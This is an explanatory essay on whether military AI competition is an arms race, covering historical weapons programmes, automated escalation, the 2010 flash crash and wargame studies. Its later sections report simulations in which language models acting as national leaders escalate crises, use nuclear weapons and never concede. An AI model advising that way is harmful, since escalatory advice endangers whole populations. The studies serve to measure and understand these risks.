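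The assumption that safety always slows development is also doubtful. A comment in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggests that a system may need to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. The first jet-powered Geran had a weak airframe, and better testing would have helped Russia compete. But this applies only to faults that make a weapon worse at fighting. Tests that protect civilians, or friendly aircraft that rarely fly nearby, may bring no military advantage that a programme manager would notice.

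The model also doesn't cover enmity above 1, where a team would accept a disaster to stop its rival from succeeding. Countries fighting for survival may feel that way.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, thinks the phrase "AI arms race" is wrong. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race requires two or more states of comparable strength whose rivalry makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a December 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put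 the share at roughly 1 per cent and said the US and China were competing over which military could adopt the technology better.

The American side of that comparison has since changed. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump requested $1.5 trillion for the Pentagon for fiscal year 2027, an increase of 42 per cent. More than $74 billion of it would go to drones and defences against them, three times the previous year's amount and about 5 per cent of the total. Much of that money would buy airframes, warheads and training, so the figure does not measure spending on AI.

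The budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office for uncrewed systems, rose from $225.9 million to nearly $54 billion, or about 240 times as much. Part of that increase is existing work under a new heading, because the request brings together all the department's work on such systems, a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 Hegseth was still asking Congress for $50 billion through a special budget procedure.

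If Congress approved the whole request, American spending would easily pass Wallace's test for growth. But the definition requires at least two states, and China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. Outside analysts believe the official figures leave out some military spending, but nobody has shown that the total is growing nearly as fast as the proposed American rate. The growth must also come from the rivalry, but the wars in Ukraine and Iran explain much of the American interest in drones. So Scharre's conclusion still holds on Wallace's definition, though his budget figures now support it less firmly.

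The spending test also has little bearing on how carefully states review weapons, because a state can skip tests without spending more, and may even save money. Scharre, who prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, accepts this and warns that believing in a race can itself lead militaries to cut corners on testing. He is describing an arms race if the term simply means that each side develops weapons in response to the other.

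### Is rushing worth it?

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of advanced AI, questioned the assumed payoffs in a 2023 article for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She compared AI developers to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They can all get there if they step carefully, but if one sprints, the ice may break under everybody.

Her objection can be stated using the first payoff table, where rushing gains a state one point whatever its rival does. Calling the situation a race does not show that this gain is larger than the loss from accidents. If the accident risk from rushing lowers a state's payoff by more than one point on average, it should wait even if its rival rushes, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

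Grace had in mind AI systems powerful enough to endanger everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a related argument about the United States and China, that whichever country builds such a system first might lose control of it. A faulty $400 drone poses no such danger, and an army that loses one in ten to software errors may still be better off than if it had waited. Grace's argument applies better to software that many weapons share, or that helps commanders plan attacks, because one fault could harm the whole force that adopted it.

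A government may not notice when rushing is unwise. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow called a vortex ring state. That airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers in April 2000. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. A domestic deadline was enough to cause the kind of rushing that people usually blame on arms races, since no rival was about to field a better tiltrotor.

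### Who benefits from a fast rival

Officials who want money, and companies that want contracts or lighter regulation, have reason to say the rival is moving fast. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that if America paused AI development for safety, it could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz's argument that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with rules. Jervis argued more generally in 1978 that when a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake, even satisfied states find it hard to cooperate.

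CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that someone could make almost any case about who is ahead in AI by choosing whether to measure deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing or business adoption. Its own review finds mixed results that point to an American lead. A rival's strength has been exaggerated before, as with the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s.

The people warning that China was moving fast could have a financial interest in saying so and still be right. It helps to look at what Chinese specialists tell one another.

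### Chinese doubts about Chinese military AI

Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and civilian university academics wrote 12. Most of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the state. The writers were addressing other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners.

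Many of them feared that the PLA was behind the United States. They worried about China's ability to collect and manage military data, build high-end sensors, protect networks, and keep communications working in an intense war. They also thought China's military standards, testing, and evaluation were not robust enough. Some warned that untrustworthy AI could hit friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war.

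These doubts suggest that China has scruples about racing ahead, but they do not show that it is content to go slowly. The same writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with the American military or overtake it. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the commission that runs China's armed forces, called it a "rare opportunity". A country that thinks it is behind has a reason to speed up. American officials also worried about falling behind China, so both sides could feel they were the ones catching up, as we would expect in a security dilemma.

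The articles have limits as evidence. Their authors may not have known about secret programmes, and Bresnick does not claim that the articles influenced policy. Because criticising the PLA can damage a career, he counted recommendations for improvement as hints of weakness, and he may sometimes have read too much into them. Censorship may also have removed the harshest criticism, but an author might stress a weakness to attract funding for research on it. The most recent article dates from 2022, before the PLA published the requests for quick AI prototypes that Probasco and colleagues studied, so some of the problems may be smaller now.

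In 2021 an American government commission on AI, quoted by Scharre, predicted that Russia and China would probably field systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. Chinese specialists' complaints about weak testing lend that prediction some support, but they also show that these specialists think an unreliable weapon would hurt their own side. If Chinese commanders agree, they gain little by rushing an untested weapon into service, and the stag hunt describes their choice about testing better than the prisoner's dilemma does. American officials would still need some way to tell whether Chinese testing had improved.

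## What do earlier weapons races show about judgement under pressure?

American leaders have often had to guess at a rival's progress when making decisions about weapons, and we can now check those guesses against archives. Fear of a German atomic bomb led them to build their own, and fear of Soviet missiles helped persuade them to build far more missiles. They then fitted missiles with several warheads each, even though arms talks with the Soviet Union had begun. In 1969, however, they gave up biological weapons.

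### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942, largely because physicists feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war, and German work stayed on a small scale. American investigators learned this in November 1944 from a German physicist's papers found in Strasbourg.

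The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because Germany had no bomb to deter. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this 40 years later and did not claim to remember the exact words, but Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy since his first weeks in charge. In September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan.

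Rotblat asked why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave as well. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In his view, most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide.

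Rotblat's departure did not start a debate, because security officials would not let him explain it. They had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone his reasons. The agreed story was that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

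Other scientists objected through official channels, but only after President Truman's advisers on the bomb had recommended, on 1 June 1945, using it on Japan without warning. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* traces the scientists' effort to a briefing at the project's Chicago laboratory the next day. Seven Chicago scientists led by James Franck finished their reply on 11 June. The Manhattan Project Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years and that an arms race was certain without international control. The scientists wanted a public demonstration before any attack on a city. The advisers reconsidered on 21 June and kept their recommendation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

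Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then collected 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. Groves held the petition until 1 August, a week after the order to attack had gone out. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how, even after the war, officials censored parts of the Franck Report before releasing it.

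Only the president could realistically have stopped the Manhattan Project. Truman took office in April 1945 and received his first full briefing less than two weeks later, when the project had cost nearly two billion dollars and the first test was under three months away. He might have made the same decision with a year to think, since the country was still at war with Japan and his advisers thought the bomb could shorten the fighting. But once the project's original purpose had gone, nobody had to justify continuing it, and it would have gone on unless someone intervened.

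### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

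Two CIA analysts, Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, later compared the forecasts with what the Soviet Union had really built. These are the numbers of ICBM launchers in the estimate that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960:

| Date | Actual number | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
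| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had good evidence that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, and assumed the Soviets would deploy it widely. But its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each launch site needed enormous support facilities, so Soviet leaders built a handful and waited for a better design.

Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were wrong. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen construction on that scale. Air Force intelligence concluded that the other agencies were failing to find the missiles, a claim that no further search of the existing evidence could have disproved.

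The Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960 as it flew to photograph suspected launch sites. That ended the flights and made the disagreement worse. The next estimate, in August, had 36 dissenting footnotes. Its forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers, favoured by the Army and Navy, to 700, favoured by the Air Force.

Several of the people involved gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that these estimates helped the Air Force as an institution and helped the Democrats campaign against a Republican administration. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted about missiles he did not have, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. But officials made an honest error too. Until 1960, they compared the missiles the Soviets could build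 with those the United States planned to build, which made the American force look small.

Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. The first usable ones arrived in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 better ones had shown two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also said that the gap was a hoax. A new estimate in September 1961, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 by mid-1961. The agencies now forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

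By then President Kennedy had already ordered a larger missile force. In his March 1961 *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961), he asked for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of 19 and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. His administration was still reviewing its defence strategy, but he told Congress that circumstances did not allow all action to wait until the review was finished. He described the extra capacity as insurance against uncertainty about what other countries could do.

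The mistaken estimates only partly explain these orders. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the popular story that officials hid the truth about the missile gap from Kennedy until he became president. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. Buying Polaris also made sense at almost any level of Soviet strength, because submarines can hide from a surprise attack and so reduce the pressure to fire first.

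The build-up continued after the September estimate. TIME's *More for Less* reports that by early 1965 the United States had more than 850 ICBMs and more than 300 Polaris missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with accurate information about Soviet plans, though he still thought the 1961 decision was right given what he knew then. His statement is unusually direct evidence for the claim that leaders under pressure approve weapons they would otherwise have rejected. But he lacked a satellite photograph, and more time to study the old evidence would not have supplied one.

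The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected to the lesson many people drew from this episode. He argued that American intelligence went on to underestimate how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, for much longer than the roughly three years of the missile gap. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,250 ICBMs, about 200 more than the United States. An official who had learned from the missile gap to discount every warning would have been wrong for most of the 1960s.

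### Several warheads on one missile

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. American planners wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to cover more targets without building more missiles. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the United States first tested such a missile in 1968 and began deploying the three-warhead Minuteman III in 1970. The formal SALT arms talks with the Soviet Union had opened in November 1969.

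Officials knew they might soon lose the chance to ban MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. Flight tests were easier to observe, so the best time for a ban was before either side had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them. In the summer of 1969, the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on MIRVs and considered where this "point of no return" lay.

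The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed even a pause in testing. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* told the defense secretary in 1969 that a test ban would limit technology in a way that was "neither desirable nor feasible", and could prevent the United States from developing a hedge against Soviet cheating. In March 1970, about three months before the first missiles entered service, Spiers of the State Department argued in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban combined with very low limits on missile defence would serve American security best.

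That spring each side proposed a ban that the other was unlikely to accept. The American version required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so the Soviets could have caught up with the Americans. A document held by the National Security Archive records a possible compromise. An American advisory committee suggested adding a ban on flight tests to a Soviet proposal because it believed the United States could adequately monitor such a ban.

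President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, did not want to give up the American lead in MIRVs. Kieninger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, argues that they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but both countries continued their programmes. The 1973 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon several options for limiting them. Under the most sweeping option, the Soviets would have no MIRVs, while the United States would stop adding to its own and give up the planned Trident submarine missile. By then Soviet designers had been working for about four years on the missiles that would carry their MIRVs.

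The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1974. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used a Soviet official's papers to reconstruct the force. By 1978–79, almost 500 Soviet ICBMs carried more than 3,000 warheads between them, compared with about 2,200 on all American ICBMs. Many American experts thought the Soviets would soon be able to destroy 90 per cent of the American ICBMs by firing only 210 of their own.

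That fear depended heavily on how accurate the Soviet warheads were. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance *R*, its chance of doing so is roughly

1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

American intelligence put the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres. Podvig found that Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres, based on flight tests. If *R* is 300 metres, one warhead has a 63 per cent chance of destroying its silo at the middle of the American range, but only 36 per cent at the middle of the Soviet one. If the Soviets fired two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and every warhead worked, about 140 silos would survive on the American estimate and about 410 on the Soviet one.

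Podvig estimates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Meanwhile, the perceived danger had helped to justify new American missiles and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme. Even if the estimates had been right, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated with enormous force.

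It is less clear whether American restraint would have prevented any of this. Podvig finds that the Soviets chose MIRVs after a fierce internal debate, as part of a plan to make sure that enough of their missiles survived an attack to strike back. He adds that missile defence played no part in the decision (*In defense of silo-based ICBMs*, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2021). The Soviets therefore had their own reasons for wanting MIRVs, and might have refused or broken a ban. Kissinger told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" (quoted in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009), but he did not say that he would have decided differently.

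Decision-makers also had enough time. The arguments against MIRVs reached both Congress and the White House during the almost two years between the first test and the first deployment.

### Giving up biological weapons in 1969

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, partly because it feared that Germany and Japan were doing the same. By the late 1960s it had a stockpile and factories, but no administration had thoroughly reviewed the policy for more than a decade. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve agent. Nerve agent is a chemical weapon, but the public outcry extended to biological weapons.

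Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, asked for a review in April 1969, and Kissinger ordered one in May. Officials from several departments spent about six months examining what the weapons could do, what the Soviets probably had, and whether the United States needed to be able to reply in kind. Outside scientists also contributed. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger, argued that the weapons were of little use to the United States and that developing them could show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale.

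The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but the military case was weak. Germs take days to make people ill, and the wind can carry them to the wrong people. The United States could also use nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the destruction of the stockpile and limited research to defence.

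Nixon gave up biological weapons in the same year that his administration resisted a halt to MIRV testing, so who was in charge cannot alone explain the different choices. Biological weapons were worth much less to the armed forces than MIRVs. The United States was better off giving them up whatever the Soviets did, so it did not need to trust the Soviets. Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons supports this explanation. The same review covered them, but he kept them because the military thought it needed them to deter Soviet chemical attacks. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals.

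The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. No Russian president admitted that the programme had existed until 1992. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still looks sound, because it never depended on the Soviet Union keeping its word. But even the United States did not fully carry it out. Senate investigators found in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxin despite his order.

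### Lessons and limits

Lack of time explains less of this history than the phrase "judgement under pressure" suggests. More than eight months passed between the discovery in Strasbourg and the bombing of Hiroshima, and Spiers made his case against MIRVs before the first ones were deployed. In both cases the objectors had no power to stop the programme, and those who did had other reasons to continue. The missile gap was the only case in which decisive information arrived after the main orders. The review of biological weapons succeeded partly because the defense secretary, whose own department held them, had asked for it.

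Secrecy did harm in different ways. American secrecy silenced Rotblat and kept Szilard's petition from Truman, while Soviet secrecy led Americans to believe in a missile gap. But the United States deployed MIRVs even though the dispute over them took place largely in public, with hearings and resolutions in Congress.

The pattern of exaggerated threats partly reflects which cases people remember. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within weeks of that estimate. Someone who chose that case, along with the underestimates Wohlstetter complained about, could make history seem to favour moving faster. All four cases here are also American, because American archives are unusually open, and writers return to them because they are instructive. They show that leaders can misjudge a rival badly and keep building after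 their original reason for doing so is gone, but they don't show how often this happens.

The programmes for the bomb, the missile force, MIRVs and biological weapons each took years, and none used automated design. All four were important enough to reach a president, while a weekly update to a drone's targeting software will probably never go higher than a programme office. The four cases also concern competition in development, so they offer little evidence about how a crisis turns into fighting. The Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack are better evidence for that.

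Satellites ended the false belief in a missile gap because an ICBM complex took many months to build and was visible from space. Satellites can't photograph a rival's targeting software, so a false belief about how good it is could last much longer.

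## Could automated forces escalate a crisis before anyone decides to?

The missile gap misled American leaders for about three years, but a crisis can escalate within minutes. Nobody has recorded a flash war, in which automated systems escalate the fighting faster than people can intervene. The best-documented case of automated systems driving each other to extremes comes from the stock market, and most of the military evidence comes from war games. The evidence is stronger for slower dangers, in which people still decide but have less time, less information, or a reason to hand the decision to a machine in advance.

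### How a flash war would start

Imagine two hostile states, A and B, whose drones patrol opposite sides of a disputed border. Each state lets its drones return fire without an operator's approval, because the enemy may destroy a drone that waits. One of B's drones mistakes a sensor glitch for an attack and fires. A's drones fire back, B's drones treat the reply as a new attack, and the exchange continues.

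Whether fighting between automated forces escalates depends on both sides' rules together. Suppose side A's drones answer each attack with 0.9 times the force they received, and side B's with 1.2 times. Each full exchange, in which both sides reply once, then increases the force by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If an exchange takes ten seconds, the fighting is ten times as intense after five minutes. If a person had to approve every reply and took a minute each time, five minutes would allow only two and a half exchanges, and the fighting would have grown by about a fifth.

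B's engineers could test their rule thoroughly and still miss this. If they assumed that A would answer with only 0.7 times the force it received, their simulations would show the fighting shrinking by 16 per cent per exchange, since 1.2 × 0.7 is 0.84. They can't check the assumption, because A keeps its software secret and will not lend B its drones for a joint trial. If each side also fields 12 new versions a year, their systems will form a new, untested combination 24 times a year. Even careful human review would not help much, because each country's reviewers see only their own side's software.

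The argument is weaker where distances are long. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour needs five minutes to reach a target ten kilometres away, so an exchange of strikes takes ten minutes. Commanders would have some time to call a halt if their radios worked. Escalation within seconds is more plausible between forces already in range of each other, or in jamming and cyberattacks. A border patrol also has a limited number of drones, and the exchange ends when they run out unless someone sends more.

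For a full flash war, software would therefore have to move reserves, pick new targets and widen the area of fighting without human approval, as well as controlling the drones. The Pentagon is building a network of AI agents to help commanders manage battles, but its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promises to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision, according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

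### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems have already set off a rapid collapse in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that they released preliminary findings 12 days after the fall and a full report on 30 September.

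The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the official summary, which explains how the programs interacted. At 2.32 p.m., with buyers already scarce, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the investment firm's program sold faster.

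Tying sales to volume is a sensible way to avoid swamping a market if high volume means plenty of real buyers. The rule failed when other programs generated the volume. B's engineers make the same kind of mistake in the border example. Their rule is reasonable, but it depends on a wrong assumption about what the other side's machines will do.

Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, describes in *Crash Cart* how traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption from futures to shares within minutes. He concluded that there was no single culprit. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier, some at a cent a share and some at $100,000.

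An automatic pause helped to stop the fall. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's system halted trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed with an industry regulator to cancel the trades made at absurd prices.

In a financial market, an exchange can halt trading for five seconds, a regulator can set limits for all traders and demand their records, and trades can be cancelled that evening. Two opposing armies have no shared authority with these powers, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Falling prices also tempt buyers, which helps slow the fall. Heavy losses in a battle may persuade a government to back down, but they may also persuade it to hit back harder.

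In other respects, automated escalation is more likely in a market. The trading programs all dealt with one another and had permission to act all day, while most weapons stay in storage until someone orders them out. The comparison shows that rules that are sensible separately can cause harm together, but not how often this would happen with military systems.

In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to American charges that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, which gave other traders a false picture of the market. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash. A third party that wanted two countries to fight might similarly feed false signals to their weapons.

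### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, used a wargame to explore how automated forces might escalate a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, which was set in a future Asian crisis in which the forces used advanced AI. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they sometimes changed the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines led to unintended escalation when systems on autonomous settings reacted with force to unexpected events.

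This was an exploratory game, not a repeated experiment, so it does not show how often such escalation would happen. The designers also had to decide how imaginary weapons would behave. Wong and colleagues recommend more games and want officials to evaluate whether new systems could escalate a crisis before relying on them. This evaluation would add to the American checks under Directive 3000.09, which already calls for tests against an enemy who adapts. Those tests mainly establish whether a weapon works as intended, but a weapon that works as intended can still make a crisis worse.

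*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a simulated standoff near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats. The teams learned whether a new AI weapon had high or low accuracy and whether its crew was well trained, then recommended how to use it. They were next told that the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and they had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

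Three versions of GPT played the same game, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which suggests they may be poor stand-ins for particular leaders.

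The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect on what the experts recommended, though 48 teams may be too few to detect a modest effect. If experienced officials treat an unreliable weapon much like a reliable one, a tester's warning may make little difference once a crisis begins.

The game could not show one escalation leading to another, because a team's choices in the first round did not change the second. Researchers have used language models to run longer contests in which each move affects the next.

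### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations with no human players. In each one, a single model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each leader chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

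The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. When there was no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, with sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent.

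Those models are now obsolete, and the result also depended on the instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the no-conflict game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to consider de-escalation before acting, its average score fell 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But their model still became more aggressive over the fortnight, and a reviewer might worry that fewer than 50 added words made so much difference, since an official who left them out would get far more aggressive advice.

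Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

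Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the scenarios' other features.

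All-out nuclear war broke out three times in Payne's simulations, but only once because a model, Gemini, deliberately chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of the other cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. A leader who stops just short of all-out war is relying on nothing going wrong. But Payne decided what an accident could do, and real nuclear arsenals have locks and procedures meant to prevent a warning from becoming a launch.

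The games may have encouraged aggression too. Every game ended with a winner, so a model that was losing as a deadline approached had little to gain in the game by holding back, while a real president in the same position would still have to consider what escalation could do to the country.

### What the simulations can predict

One game is a poor guide to the next if the same model gives different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and the wording. They put every prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts.

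The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use also varied by model, from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the scenarios were otherwise identical.

The language of the instructions can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which one country had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, and only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A ministry that tested a model in one language could therefore learn little about how it would advise an ally's staff in another.

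Simulations can still show that an outcome is possible and help identify what makes it more likely, such as a deadline. They can also compare two versions of a system under the same conditions before anyone fields the new one. They can't supply the probability of a war, because there is no record of real crises between AI-assisted nuclear powers to check them against. Games with human players have a related limit. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against reusing combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because military and political questions require different information.

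Most of the experiments with language models concern advisers or leaders, not weapons, and the targeting software on a drone works quite differently from a model that writes about strategy. No army is known to have put a chatbot in charge of its nuclear forces, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, predicts that without shared limits on autonomous weapons an "escalatory spiral" of accidents and miscalculations "will likely soon follow", but the experiments do not justify that much confidence.

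### Petrov and the time to check

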